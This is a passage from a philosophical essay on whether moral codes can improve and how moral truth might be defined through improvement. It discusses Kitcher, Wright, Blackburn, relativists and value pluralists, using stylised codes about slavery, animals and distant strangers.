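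A better reply is that Marcus has considered too little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that Rawls held that people have considered judgements at every level of generality, not only about particular cases. Marcus may also believe that slavery is wrong because of what it does to the slave. If this counts as agreeing with "nobody may own a slave" and conflicting with the citizens-only rule, each rule earns 8 points. If he also believes that nobody deserves slavery because of where they were born, "nobody may own a slave" wins by 10 to 8, and he ends up with C. But he may hold neither belief and may instead believe that foreigners are naturally inferior, in which case considering more of his beliefs would only make matters worse.

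The result also depends on how we score simplicity. We treated "only citizens are protected" as a simple rule, but we could also state it as "nobody may own a slave, except a foreign one" and subtract 3 points for the exception. It would then score 5 points on Marcus's original judgements, while "nobody may own a slave" would score 6, so he would end up with C. A rule's simplicity therefore depends on how we word it, just as the number of mistakes in a code depends on how we list the propositions.

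### Using the tests together

The bias test can help repair the fit test. Suppose Marcus owns foreigners who grew up in the city and trades in prisoners of war. He has most to gain from permitting slavery in these two cases, so he has good reason to set aside his judgements about them. "Nobody may own a slave" fits all three of his remaining judgements, while "only citizens are protected" fits two. He therefore chooses the first rule, applies it to the cases he set aside, and arrives at C. He borrows no moral judgement from Livia, but he does have to accept that his profits make him an unreliable judge.

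The tests therefore all support C over B for people who accept modest assumptions, such as that a foreigner's suffering counts for something and that owners should not be the only judges of slavery. They support B over A on much the same grounds. A permits everything B permits and also lets people enslave fellow citizens, so it allows more altruism failures. The people who profit from enslaving citizens are also no more reliable judges than those who profit from enslaving foreigners.

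It is harder to say whether D improves on C. People who eat meat have an interest in denying that they have duties to animals, so the bias test gives D some support. But Kitcher's conversation requires everyone affected to take part, and animals can't. Someone would have to speak for them, and the participants would first have to agree that people should respond to animals' wishes. Many people's judgements about animals also conflict, since they object to cruelty to dogs but accept similar treatment of pigs. They could make their views more coherent by protecting the pigs or by caring less about the dogs.

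None of the tests ranks D against E. One responds to the needs of animals and the other to the needs of distant strangers, and Kitcher's account has no fixed rule for weighing these needs against each other. People have an interest in rejecting both views, because meat is pleasant and helping strangers costs money. Setting aside these interests might lead someone from C to D or from C to E, but it would not show which of the two is better.

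## Can moral truth be defined by improvement?

People can often tell that C improves on B without consulting a complete moral truth. Some philosophers go further and explain moral truth in terms of improvement. They hold that a moral claim is true if it would survive all further improvements in people's moral views. This reverses the approach of Popper and Niiniluoto, who took the truth as fixed and asked how close each view came to it.

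### Agreement at the end of inquiry

Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of American pragmatism, proposed an account of this kind for truth in general. In an 1878 essay he defined truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". Astronomers who measure the speed of light by different methods may get different results at first, but their results converge as they improve their methods. If moral inquiry works like this, slavery is wrong provided that everyone who kept investigating would eventually condemn it. The final opinion would then include C's ban on slavery but not B's permission to enslave foreigners.

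This account works only if inquiry has an end, or at least a limit it approaches, but moral codes might improve forever without approaching any limit. Suppose people settle one moral question each year and never have a reason to reopen it, but new questions never run out. Then there is no final opinion, and people never have all the relevant information. Yet it still seems natural to call the settled answers true.

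### Warrant that lasts

Crispin Wright's notion of *superassertibility* covers this case without a final stage. In the version that Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, gives, a statement is superassertible if people could be justified in asserting it in some state of information, and would remain justified however much that information grew or improved. Hoffmann, in *Truth, Superassertability, and Conceivability*, quotes a fuller definition, which has five parts:

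- The statement "is, or can be, warranted". Somebody must be able to have a good reason for it, though nobody needs to have one yet. "Slavery is wrong" could meet this condition in a society where nobody had thought of objecting to slavery.
- "Some warrant for it" must survive, though others may fail. If people first condemned slavery because an oracle told them to, and the oracle turned out to be a fraud, they might still have other good reasons.
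- The warrant must survive "arbitrarily close scrutiny of its pedigree", meaning any investigation of where it came from. An argument for B that persuades only slave owners would probably fail here.
- It must survive "arbitrarily extensive increments" to people's information. A claim that new testimony would refute is not superassertible, however well the present evidence supports it.
- It must survive "other forms of improvement" in that information. The definition doesn't list these, and in ethics much depends on what they are.

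Wright thinks a word expresses truth if it obeys certain platitudes. The main one is that a statement is true if and only if things are as it says, so "Slavery is wrong" is true if and only if slavery is wrong. For superassertibility to obey this platitude, whatever has lasting warrant must be so, and whatever is so must be capable of lasting warrant.

Hoffmann argues that both requirements can fail. A brain in a vat, fed with false experiences, might have lasting warrant for a false belief. And if a creature once lived in a part of the universe that nobody can ever reach, it is true that the creature existed, but nobody could ever be justified in saying so. These are objections to superassertibility as an account of *all* truth. Wright recommends it only for subjects in which we can make no sense of a truth that humans could not recognise even in principle. His example is comedy, because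 it is hard to see how a joke could be funny if no human could ever find it funny. He says that many people would feel similarly about morality. But someone who thinks right and wrong depend on the will of God, or on the total consequences of an action, can easily imagine a moral truth that nobody could discover.

Wright's account has two further problems. Smith's *Superassertibility and the equivalence schema* argues that Wright's proof that superassertibility can obey the main platitude relies on a premise he has not properly motivated. Edwards's *Anti-realist truth and concepts of superassertibility* (1996) points out that many tests are unreliable even under ideal conditions. Suppose each witness is right nine times out of ten, and one correctly reports that the owners in a distant colony starve their slaves. There is a one in a hundred chance that the next two witnesses will both wrongly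 deny it, and most of the testimony would then be against a true report. If warrant has to survive every possible addition to the evidence, an unlucky run like this is enough to disqualify a true statement. Edwards revises superassertibility to allow for such tests.

Another of Wright's platitudes is that truth does not come in degrees. C can still be truer than B, because its claim about enslaving foreigners may have lasting warrant while B's does not.

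### Being wrong without moral facts

Expressivists especially need such an account, because if moral judgements express attitudes and no moral facts lie behind them, it is unclear what a person could be wrong about. Blackburn answers this as part of his quasi-realism. On his account, when Livia, who condemns all slavery, says "I might be wrong", she is worried that some improvement in her outlook, perhaps knowing more or thinking more coherently, would change her mind, not that her attitude fails to match a fact.

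In *Spreading the Word* (1984), Blackburn proposes that a moral judgement is true if it belongs to the best possible set of attitudes, which is the set a person would reach by taking every opportunity to improve their attitudes. This resembles Peirce's account of truth, but it concerns improvement in attitudes rather than in descriptions of the world.

Wright doubts that expressivists have solved the Frege–Geach problem. Suppose someone thinks that slavery is wrong, and that if slavery is wrong, so is trading in slaves. On Blackburn's early proposal, to have the second thought is roughly to endorse disapproving of the trade if one disapproves of slavery. On this view, a person who has both thoughts but doesn't disapprove of the trade has failed to live up to her values. Wright objects that she is being irrational, which is a worse failure. Expressivists have since made other proposals.

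Wright (1985), in a review of Blackburn's *Spreading the Word*, argues that complete success would also be awkward for Blackburn. If an expressivist can say everything a realist says, including that it is true that slavery is wrong, she will find it hard to state what she denies. This is a problem for expressivism as a theory, but it would not stop her from calling C truer than B.

### What progress would keep

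Kitcher measures ethical progress by how well ethics fulfils its functions, and he defines ethical truth in terms of that progress. Mantzavinos (2012) sets out the definition in *The Ethical Project. A Dialogue*, an imaginary conversation between Kitcher and a student. On this definition, "Slavery is wrong" is true if people would adopt the rule against slavery through progressive changes and then keep it through an indefinite series of further progressive changes.

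The definition concerns the rules people would adopt, so "slavery is wrong" can be true in a society that has never questioned slavery. If truth depended instead on the rules people actually adopt, slavery would never have been wrong had a plague killed everyone before abolition.

But the definition is still too loose. Imagine a society moves from A to B, so that citizens may now enslave only foreigners. It then treats its animals slightly better every year, forever, and never reconsiders slavery. B's rule came in through a progressive change and lasts through an endless series of further ones, so it seems to count as true under the definition.

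Kitcher could reply that progress must address the most serious problems. In the dialogue he says that ethics at its most progressive responds to the most powerful remaining sources of social conflict, and slavery is often one of these. He could also require a true rule to last through *every* progressive series of changes. B's rule would then fail, because some progressive series lead to C. But a good rule would also fail if one series replaced it with something just as good.

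### When improvements branch

Suppose improvement leads some people from C to D and others from C to E. Both groups continue to improve their views until they disagree only about whom to help when an animal and a stranger need the same help and there is enough for only one of them. The first group says one must help the animal, and the second says the stranger. No change that either group would regard as an improvement would alter its answer.

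In Mantzavinos's dialogue, Kitcher accepts that two ethical traditions might each make progress forever without anyone being able to combine what they had achieved. In that case, he says, there is no determinate truth on the matters that divide them. There would still be truths in the area they share, so "slavery is wrong" could be true even if nothing settled the question about the animal and the stranger. Wright similarly says that if a disagreement about a joke can't be resolved even in principle, we hesitate to call either opinion true.

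This conclusion is hard to state consistently. Suppose we say that "one must help the animal" is not true, and that its denial is not true either. By Wright's main platitude, the first claim implies that it is not the case that one must help the animal. The second implies the negation of that, so the two claims contradict each other. To avoid the contradiction, we would have to give up the platitude for questions of this kind, or say only that nothing *settles* whether one must help the animal, without saying that neither answer is true.

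For superassertibility, the danger is that both answers might count as true. The definition asks only for *some* state of information from which the warrant would last, and each group might have one. If the groups differ only in what they know, they can prevent this by pooling their information:

1. Suppose the first group has lasting warrant for "one must help the animal", and the second has lasting warrant for its denial.
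2. The pooled information is an enlargement of what each group knew.
3. So the pooled information would have to warrant both the claim and its denial, which is impossible.
4. So at least one group's warrant was not lasting.

The groups may instead differ in their moral standards, which earlier improvements have shaped. Pooling their information would not then produce a single set of standards, so step 2 would no longer give a point at which their warrants must agree.

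Blackburn illustrates branching with an example from David Hume, who observed that a reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Suppose two readers have developed equally well, and one prefers Ovid while the other prefers Tacitus. Blackburn thinks that once they realise this, neither should keep insisting that his favourite is the better writer. Recognising the branch is itself an improvement, and it returns them to what they share.

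If this works for the animal and the stranger, each group will give up its claim about which one we must help and agree that we may help either. But that is a third moral view, and the groups will reach it only if each accepts that the other's standards have developed equally well. The first group may think that anyone who passes over the animal has missed something important. It would then consider the second group mistaken, while Blackburn would treat the two views as equally developed branches.

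An expressivist can't easily rule out branching, because she thinks moral views reflect people's attitudes, and attitudes can differ. *Quasi‐realism and Relativism*, a book review, argues that this claim would be hollow if moral views couldn't differ along with attitudes. But allowing such differences could legitimise the moral views of groups that are in conflict.

### My mistakes and yours

Blackburn's account works well for most moral doubts. Livia can think that she has overlooked some facts or has been inconsistent, and that she would change her mind if she corrected these faults. But Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, argues that the account fails for *fundamental* mistakes, which would remain even after every improvement. To see why, compare Livia with Marcus, who has made his moral views consistent by permitting the enslavement of foreigners:

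1. A person's moral view is mistaken only if some improvement in her outlook would lead her to give it up.
2. Suppose Livia's condemnation of slavery would survive every change that she would count as an improvement.
3. Livia has to use her own standards to decide what counts as an improvement. So, as far as she can judge, no improvement would lead her to give up her view.
4. She must therefore conclude that her view is not mistaken.
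5. Now suppose Marcus's view would survive every change that *he* would count as an improvement.
6. By Livia's standards, Marcus would improve if he came to care about foreigners, and he would then give up his view.
7. So Livia can conclude that Marcus is mistaken, even though nothing he would call an improvement would correct him.

Livia is still fallible under this argument. She may well doubt step 2 and suspect that some improvement would change her mind. But she can't think that her view would survive every improvement and *still* be wrong, although she can think that about Marcus when he judges improvements by his own standards. Marcus can make the same argument with the names exchanged, so each of them is immune to fundamental error from their own point of view but not from the other's.

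In 2009, Blackburn replied by rejecting step 1 as a definition. On his view, "Livia's condemnation of slavery is mistaken" just means that slavery is not wrong. Wondering whether an improvement would change her mind is a way to take possible error seriously, but it is not what "mistaken" means. The meaning of the words therefore doesn't let her infer "my view is true" from "my view would survive every improvement", and she might reject that inference as conceited.

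This removes the contradiction but leaves open what Livia is thinking. A realist can say she is imagining a moral fact that no improvement would reveal. An expressivist needs another account, and critics say Blackburn's reply does not provide a general one.

One later reply depends on the difference between "would" and "could". Suppose Livia plans to live for a year among people who disagree with her, and sees this as a way to improve her outlook. She may think that she *would* come back with the same view but that she *could* come back with a different one. If doubting herself means only that an improvement could change her mind, she can doubt a view she expects to keep. But this reply does not explain how she could doubt a view that no improvement could change.

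An expressivist might instead accept the asymmetry and compare it with ordinary belief. Anyone except Livia can sensibly say "It is raining, but Livia doesn't believe it". The comparison helps less than it seems to, because Livia can still say "if I believe that it is raining, I might be wrong", whereas on the simple version of Blackburn's account she can't say "if my view would survive every improvement, it might be wrong".

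Egan's objection can also make quasi-realists sound smug. *Gibbardian Humility* (2014) tries to weaken this charge by considering what smugness is. Someone who listens carefully to her opponents and changes her mind when they have good arguments is not smug in the usual sense, whatever theory of truth she accepts. This defends how Livia may behave, but it does not explain what she means when she wonders whether even her best possible outlook would be wrong.

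### Is the definition circular?

All these definitions depend on "improvement", and people usually use moral judgements to decide what counts as a moral improvement. This circularity is harmful only in some cases.

Circularity is harmful here if "improvement" means getting nearer to the truth. Calling a claim true would then mean that it would survive changes that bring people nearer to the truth, which doesn't explain what truth is. As with the tests of progress, circularity is also harmful if the standard assumes the point in dispute, for example by counting a change as an improvement only if it preserves slavery.

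Wright draws attention to a useful test in Blackburn's book. It concerns statements of the form "if a person forms her beliefs only by proper methods and ends up believing something, it is true." Blackburn thinks such statements should generally be acceptable but not trivial, because even good methods can lead to mistakes, and he objects that defining truth as coherence makes them trivial. Definitions by improvement pass this test for any inquiry that people could complete, because the next improvement might always overturn the result, but fail it for a view that would survive *every* improvement, since they make such a view true by definition. Egan's objection exposes the same gap.

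According to Rottschaefer's *The Moral Realism of Pragmatic Naturalism* (2012), Kitcher considered explaining progress by the preferences that people would keep in the long run, but he could not identify the progressive preferences without circularity. He therefore appealed to the functions of ethics instead. The student in Mantzavinos's dialogue replies that "function" is "crypto-normative", meaning that it appears to describe what ethics does but also assumes something about what ethics ought to do.

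Wright accepts that people can judge moral progress only from within a moral point of view, using the same sensibilities they are trying to improve. This is circular in the way that using memory to check memory is circular. To check a date, someone may have to remember where she put her diary, but the diary can still show that she had the date wrong. Similarly, values that a defender of B already holds can count against her belief in slavery.

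Even if the circularity is harmless, it prevents the definitions from explaining moral truth to someone who has no idea what would make one moral outlook better than another. People who already make such comparisons can learn from the definitions only how those comparisons are related to truth.

### No standard, several, or one nobody knows

If there are no moral facts, quasi-realism is the most suitable account, because it explains talk of moral truth in terms of attitudes and their improvement. An error theorist would reject it. Wright asks why she shouldn't call acceptable moral claims true if she still distinguishes them from unacceptable ones and this distinction guides ordinary moral argument. She could answer that ordinary moral thought is too deeply committed to independent moral facts for "true" to mean anything less. Wright allows that this might be right, but he knows of no promising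 argument for it.

If there are several standards, Kitcher's definition fits better. It allows for truths that all the progressive traditions share and leaves the remaining questions without a determinate answer. Superassertibility can also fit this case, because Wright says the standards of moral argument may turn out to be local to a culture or a period. "One must help the animal" might then have lasting warrant by one group's standards but not by another's.

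If there is one standard that nobody knows, superassertibility fits it only if people could discover the truth by improving their views. It rules out a moral truth that even the best inquiry would miss. Realism allows such a truth, so if realism is true, Livia can coherently wonder whether even her best possible outlook would be wrong. Wright thinks this is little comfort, because if moral thinking did not tend to converge, a realist would have to say that some cultures, possibly including ours, are doomed to miss the moral facts.

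### Does success need moral facts?

Realists can also argue that defining truth by improvement doesn't explain why people's moral efforts ever succeed. Rottschaefer accepts most of Kitcher's account of progress and agrees that progress is an increase in moral value before it is an increase in moral truth. But he thinks people could not reliably improve their practices unless they were responding to something, since believing that a code works doesn't make it work. If John Woolman's unease about slavery helped to produce a better code, Rottschaefer argues, it was because Woolman detected, through compassion, a morally important feature of the slaves' situation.

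He calls such features *moral affordances*, meaning opportunities in a situation for someone to bring about something of moral value. A hurt child, for example, gives other people an opportunity to help. The opportunity exists before anyone notices it, so on this view there are moral properties to respond to before anyone makes progress.

Rottschaefer's evidence comes from studies of how children learn moral norms. Parents can threaten or punish a child, withdraw their affection, or point out how her behaviour affects other people. The third method, which psychologists call induction, works best for getting children to adopt a norm as their own. In Rottschaefer's example, Sonia is hitting her baby brother, and her mother points out that she is hurting him. If Sonia learns that hitting him is wrong, the harm to her brother is part of the explanation. Rottschaefer uses this to argue against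 Gilbert Harman, who holds that a person's upbringing is enough to explain her moral judgements and that moral facts explain nothing.

The studies are good evidence that harm helps to explain moral learning, but Harman could accept that. He could say that Sonia's upbringing taught her to condemn harm, and that the harm then caused her to condemn the hitting. To establish a moral fact, Rottschaefer must also show that the wrongness of the hitting consists in the harm or is connected with it.

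Wright sets realists the harder test of showing that moral facts explain things other than moral beliefs. Ice on a pond can explain why someone believes the pond is frozen. It can also explain why the goldfish gather at the bottom, why a person slips, and why a thermometer on the surface reads zero. Wright doubts that an obligation could explain anything besides beliefs unless somebody first recognised it.

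A realist can answer that if the wrongness of slavery consists in what it does to slaves, that wrongness explains their injuries and early deaths as well as other people's disapproval. But a defender of B can accept all these explanations and still deny that the injuries make it wrong to enslave foreigners. Harm does not always involve wrongdoing, since a surgeon may hurt a patient without doing wrong. Rottschaefer himself thinks that compassion provides only fallible evidence, and that people also need theory and discussion to work out what is morally good.

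## How does this differ from relativism and pluralism?

A defender of slavery and a critic of it may agree about every injury it causes and still disagree about whether it is wrong. Someone who has lost hope of settling the disagreement may say that each of them is right in their own way. Saying so need not mean abandoning the claim that the critic's view is better, although it sounds that way. Protagoras, one of the earliest known relativists, held that some judgements are better than others even though none is truer.

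### Better but not truer

In the fifth century BC, Protagoras said that man is the measure of all things. Plato took this to mean that things are, for each person, as they seem to that person. In the *Theaetetus*, Socrates defends the idea on Protagoras's behalf. Food that tastes bitter to a sick man and pleasant to a healthy one is bitter for the first and pleasant for the second, so neither is mistaken. But the healthy man's condition is better, and a doctor can use drugs to bring the sick man into it. A wise teacher likewise uses words to replace worse judgements with better ones. He doesn't replace false judgements with true ones, because on this view nobody judges falsely.

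Socrates extends this to cities. If a city thinks something is just, then it is just for that city for as long as the city thinks so. But a wise adviser can make beneficial things seem just in place of harmful ones. On this view, slavery is just for the citizens of B. An adviser who persuades them to adopt C may improve their city, but he does not correct an error.

Plato replies that some people predict the future better than others. Suppose a patient thinks he will not have a fever tomorrow, and his doctor thinks he will. They can't both be right, and the doctor is more likely to be. Similarly, a wine-grower can predict better than a musician whether a wine will turn out sweet. Protagoras himself charged high fees because he claimed to know better than other people which speeches would persuade a court. Cities make laws to bring future benefits, so an adviser is wise only if his predictions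 about those benefits turn out to be true, not merely true for him.

This shows that Protagoras needs some truths that aren't relative, but they don't have to be moral truths. An adviser might correctly predict that C will lead to fewer revolts and fewer early deaths among foreigners. A slave owner could accept the prediction and reply that C will also ruin him. This difficulty is easy to miss in the medical example because the sick man usually wants to be healthy too. In B, the people who would benefit most from the cure are not the ones who have to agree to it.

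### How much modern relativists allow

Some later relativists rejected even Protagoras's claim that some views are better than others. In 1947, during the United Nations debate about human rights, the American Anthropological Association declared that nobody can show that one culture's values are better than another's. Most philosophers who now defend relativism allow more comparison than this.

Gilbert Harman's relativism concerns judgements about what a person morally ought to do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Harman thinks such a judgement implies that the person has reasons that would motivate her. She is likely to have these reasons only if she has implicitly agreed with other people about what to do, since being rational is not enough to provide them. The judgement therefore applies only among parties to the agreement. If slave owners in B have never accepted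 any agreement that protects foreigners, a visitor from C can't truly tell them, in Harman's sense, that they ought to free their slaves. She can still call slavery evil by her own standards, because Harman restricts his claim to judgements that imply such reasons.

The citizens of B might have agreed to more than they realise. If they have also agreed never to make anyone suffer for another person's profit, their agreement is inconsistent, and C is one way to repair it. If they haven't, C is just a different agreement. Harman also thought that such agreements reflect the bargaining power of the people who make them. He used this to explain why most people consider the duty not to harm others stricter than the duty to help them, since rich and poor both gain from the first while the second mainly burdens the rich. This plausibly explains how people came to have the duties they recognise,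 but it is a poor reason to accept those duties as they stand, because enslaved foreigners have almost no bargaining power and animals have none.

John MacFarlane's version of relativism can explain how a person can say that she *used* to be wrong, which simpler versions cannot. Suppose a citizen of B says that people may enslave foreigners, and later comes to accept C. One kind of relativist, usually called a contextualist, thinks her earlier words meant that B's norms permit this. That is still true, so she has nothing to take back. MacFarlane holds that her words meant the same then as they would now, and that their truth depends on the standards of whoever assesses them. By her present standards, what she said was false, and she should withdraw it.

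This fits the way people talk about moral improvement, but it applies equally in reverse. A citizen of C who comes to accept B should withdraw her earlier condemnation of slavery. We can use MacFarlane's theory to work out which past claims each of them should take back, but not which of them has improved. If we say the first has, other people will assess that claim by their own standards too.

David Wong allows the most moral variation. He thinks there are several true moralities, but that the functions of morality limit which ones can be true. In *Functionalist Conceptions of Moral Progress and the Plurality of Ways of Life*, Sodoma describes the two functions Wong has in mind, which are to help people cooperate for mutual benefit and to help each person order inclinations that would otherwise conflict. Moral norms can serve these functions more or less well, so a change that helps them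 do so better is an improvement. Kitcher's account of progress has the same structure but is based on a different function. So does the account of David Velleman, another relativist, who thinks shared ways of life exist to make people intelligible to one another.

Sodoma points out that, on all three accounts, we can identify progress without specifying an end point. She also thinks it is an advantage that progress need not make moralities more alike. Enlightenment philosophers often expected all societies to converge, in practice on European institutions, and this expectation helped to justify colonial rule. Wong distinguishes moralities centred on family and community from those centred on individual rights, and thinks both kinds can be adequate. A society with D and a society with E might likewise keep improving for ever without coming to agree.

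Wong's functions less clearly rank C above B, since a slave society can be well coordinated. Sodoma acknowledges the worry that accounts of this kind may endorse norms most of us consider immoral, but assumes for the sake of argument that some version can avoid it. Wong's answer includes a further constraint, that a true morality can't use falsehoods, such as the claim that some people are naturally inferior, to justify subordinating them. This rules out the most common defence of slavery, but an owner could still say that foreigners, though his equals in every way, are not members of his city.

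Of these three, Wong's view comes closest to comparative moral truth, because if B's code fails to serve the functions of morality, it fails by a standard that B's citizens share with everyone else. Harman and MacFarlane can explain why people in C call their code better, but not why B's citizens should care.

### Reforming conventions

Buddhist philosophers have argued for centuries over whether people can improve their beliefs if there is no ultimate truth. The Madhyamaka school, which Nāgārjuna founded in India in about the second century, holds that nothing has a nature independent of everything else. On one influential reading, this leaves only conventional truths, the ones people rely on in everyday life. Candrakīrti, a seventh-century member of the school, said he accepted whatever the world accepts on such matters.

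The scholar Tom Tillemans has asked how far someone with this view can reform conventional truth. If "true" means only "generally accepted", nobody can correct a belief that everyone holds. Tillemans calls this a dismal form of relativism, and Kamalaśīla, an eighth-century philosopher of the same school, had already objected to it. But a person can deny an ultimate truth without accepting this relativism, because people's conventions include ways of checking beliefs as well as the beliefs themselves. By ordinary standards, a man who mistakes a rope for a snake in the dark is wrong, even if the whole village agrees with him.

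A reformer in B could use the same resource. If her fellow citizens apply their own ways of checking to slavery, they may give up their belief in it, although nothing outside their conventions has refuted it. They would be correcting their views by standards they already have, as on Wright's account of moral progress. But if the ordinary ways of checking do not decide between D and E, there is no ultimate truth that could.

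### Several values, each of them real

Value pluralists agree with relativists that there may be no single best way to live, but their reason is that there are several basic values that don't reduce to one. Isaiah Berlin, whose lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) made the view well known, argued that liberty, equality, justice and mercy are all genuine values and that they conflict. Giving the strong more liberty, for example, may leave the weak with less equality. Berlin therefore thought the idea of a society that fully realised every value was incoherent, not just unattainable.

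Berlin denied that this made him a relativist. If one person likes coffee and another likes champagne, they have different tastes and nothing to argue about. But someone who gives up some liberty for equality loses something of real value, and she can recognise that value whichever she chooses. Berlin also thought that some practices, including slavery, lay beyond any reasonable compromise. So he would rank C above B, even though he rejected the idea of a perfect code. He would probably have said that choosing either D or E sacrifices something the other protects.

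Pluralists need a way to get from several values to an overall ranking. Hedden and Muñoz, in *Dimensions of Value*, start from a principle called Strong Pareto: if one thing is better than another on one value and at least as good on all the others, it is better overall. This ranks C above B, provided that B is not better on any value. A defender of B might say that slavery gives citizens more leisure, and that leisure is valuable. The principle would then no longer apply, and a pluralist would have to argue that leisure gained this way doesn't count in B's favour, or counts for much less than the slaves' freedom. Ranking D and E is harder still, because each does better on a value that most people take seriously.

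However, the lack of a common unit does not by itself prevent a ranking, because we can correctly judge that one thing is better than another without being able to measure how much better it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* distinguishes *incommensurable* values, which we cannot measure on the same scale, from *incomparable* things, which we cannot rank at all. C may still be better than B even if freedom and leisure are incommensurable.

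### The small-improvement argument

An argument that the philosopher Joseph Raz made famous, and that Ruth Chang developed, suggests that options people hesitate between, such as D and E, are often not equally good. Someone choosing between a career as a clarinettist and a career as a lawyer might judge that neither is better. Adding ten dollars to the clarinettist's salary would make the musical career slightly better than it was, but it still would not seem better than the legal career. If the two careers had been exactly equal, the extra ten dollars would have made the musical career the better one.

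The same argument applies to the codes. Let D+ be identical to D except that it also bans one cruel and rarely used kind of animal trap.

1. D is not better than E, and E is not better than D.
2. D+ is better than D.
3. D+ is not better than E.
4. If D and E were equally good, anything better than D would also be better than E.
5. D+ would then be better than E, by 2 and 4, which contradicts 3.
6. So D and E are not equally good.

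Steps 1 and 6 imply that neither code is better and that they are not equally good. Many philosophers conclude that such things are incomparable. Chang thinks they can be compared, and that there is a fourth possible result besides "better", "worse" and "equally good", which she calls being *on a par*.

Chang's reason for preferring parity to incomparability also uses small changes. We start with a very weak version of D, which adds to C only the duty not to kick dogs. E is clearly better than this version. We then strengthen the duties to animals a little at a time until we reach D. Chang holds that a small change in one respect can't make two comparable things incomparable. If so, D and E are comparable, because we started with a comparable pair and made only small changes of this kind. None of the three usual relations holds between D and E, so a fourth must hold.

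This resembles the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain of sand never stops a heap from being a heap, so a single grain must still be a heap. We could equally say that if a version of D is worse than E, one small improvement always leaves it worse. E would then be better than every version of D, however strong. Chang does not believe this, so small steps can evidently add up to a change that no single step seems to make.

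Premises 1 and 3 of the small-improvement argument are also open to doubt. Someone who has studied codes D and E and can't tell which is better doesn't have to accept premise 1, that neither is better. Her hesitation is equally good evidence that one is slightly better and she can't see which.

### Is it only vagueness?

The economist and philosopher John Broome offers another explanation in *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (1997). He thinks there is no definite answer to whether Salisbury Cathedral is more impressive than Stonehenge, and argues that this is because "more impressive than" is vague, as "bald" is.

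We can apply his argument to the codes by imagining a long series of versions of D, from one that treats animals so well that it is clearly better than E down to one that is clearly worse. We cannot rank some of the middle versions against E. Believers in incomparability or parity say it is false that these versions are better than E and false that E is better than them. Broome says each claim is neither true nor false.

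He argues that the middle zone can't be of the first kind unless its edges are perfectly sharp:

1. Consider a version of D near the upper edge of the zone. It is false that E is better than this version.
2. If the edge is vague, it is neither true nor false that this version is better than E.
3. If it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y.
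4. So this version *is* better than E, which contradicts step 2.

The edge would therefore have to be sharp, so banning one more kind of trap could change a version of D from definitely not better than E to definitely better. Broome finds this hard to believe and concludes that ordinary comparisons, including "better than", are vague throughout the middle zone.

The argument depends on step 3, which Broome calls the *collapsing principle*. He supports it with an example. Canberra's suburbs are named after great Australians, and suppose an official has to name the next one after either Exe or Wye. It is false that Wye is the greater Australian, but it is not false that Exe is. Broome says that the official need not hesitate, because Exe has a clear advantage, and that this could not be so obvious unless Exe *were* the greater.

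Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, considers the collapsing principle dubious, and Dorr and colleagues give a counterexample. Suppose a sculptor is halfway through soldering a bronze crown onto a statue, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze is not heavier than the statue, and it is not definitely false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. The principle then implies that the statue is heavier, so it must include some of the crown. Similarly, the statue is not heavier than the original bronze and the crown together, and it is not definitely false that they are heavier than the statue. The principle then implies that they are heavier, so the statue must leave out some of the crown. It follows that only part of the crown belongs to the statue, which nobody believes. The official may have a good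 reason to choose Exe, but it does not follow that Exe is greater.

Broome could be right about vagueness even if this argument for it fails. He admits that his own view also has an awkward boundary, between versions of D for which it is true that D is better than E and versions for which it is not true, but he accepts this as the lesser evil.

The difference between parity and vagueness matters to anyone who has to choose. If D and E are on a par, it is a mistake to say that D is better. If the case is vague, a society could permissibly make "better" more precise by deciding to count animals' interests more heavily, or by deciding the opposite.

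### Is everything comparable?

Dorr and colleagues defend Comparability, a principle that rules out both parity and incomparability. Under this principle, either one of D and E is better or they are equally good. Their main evidence is how people ordinarily reason. If someone says that Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, we conclude that Kyle's is better. That would be a bad inference if the two papers could be incomparable, because Taylor's could then fail to be as good as Kyle's without Kyle's being better.

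An opponent might answer that we use "better" only when we assume the things are comparable, so the inference is safe whenever we make it. Dorr and colleagues test this with the sentence "Even if Taylor's paper is better than Kyle's, she will only get an A−". The sentence sounds fine even when one paper is better written and the other more accurate. If using "better" required assuming comparability, we would expect the sentence to sound presumptuous in that case.

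Their other argument starts from a principle they call Strong Monotonicity. If Kara is healthy and Sam is not, then Kara is healthier than Sam. Likewise, if one code is good and another is not, the first is better. Suppose we improve a poor version of D in tiny steps until it is good:

1. At some step, one version is not good and the next version is.
2. If small improvements never settle such comparisons, some version of E is incomparable with both.
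3. If that version of E is good, it is better than the version of D that is not.
4. If it is not good, the good version of D is better than it.
5. Either way, it is comparable with one of them, which contradicts step 2.

Believers in incomparability could say that a good code is never incomparable with one that isn't good. But the same argument applies to "very good" and "extremely good", so they would need a great many such exceptions. It would be odd if a ten-dollar raise settled the choice between music and law at a few special salaries but not at most others.

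In a companion paper, *Consequences of comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021) suggest that the small-improvement argument seems convincing because people often say "not better" when they are entitled to say only "not definitely better". People may also change what they mean by "equally good" partway through the argument. In a loose sense, D and E might be equally good, and banning one more trap would make no difference. In the exact sense, the ban would make a difference, but then we have little reason to be sure that neither code was better to begin with.

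*In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) defends the possibility that some things are incomparable in value against the arguments from Strong Monotonicity. An example shows why one might doubt the principle. One teacher knows and explains her subject adequately, and we call her good. Another knows his subject brilliantly but explains it slightly less than adequately, and we hesitate to call him good. Yet it isn't obvious that she is the better teacher. If "good" requires a minimum in several respects, something can miss one minimum by a little and make up for it in another respect. Defenders of Comparability could answer that if he is at least as good as she is, we should call him good too. But that assumes we can rank them, which is the point in dispute.

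This example does not explain why "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's" seems to imply that Kyle's is better, and I find that argument harder to answer. Still, ordinary uses of "better" may be a weak guide to D and E. The inference feels safe for papers, soups and salaries, where people are used to reaching an overall verdict, but many people have never reached one about moral codes that require weighing animals against strangers.

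Dorr and colleagues think that if Comparability is true, there is almost always exactly one thing a person ought to do. A legislature choosing between D and E would then nearly always have a single right choice, even if nobody could work out which it was.

### What people believe about moral truth

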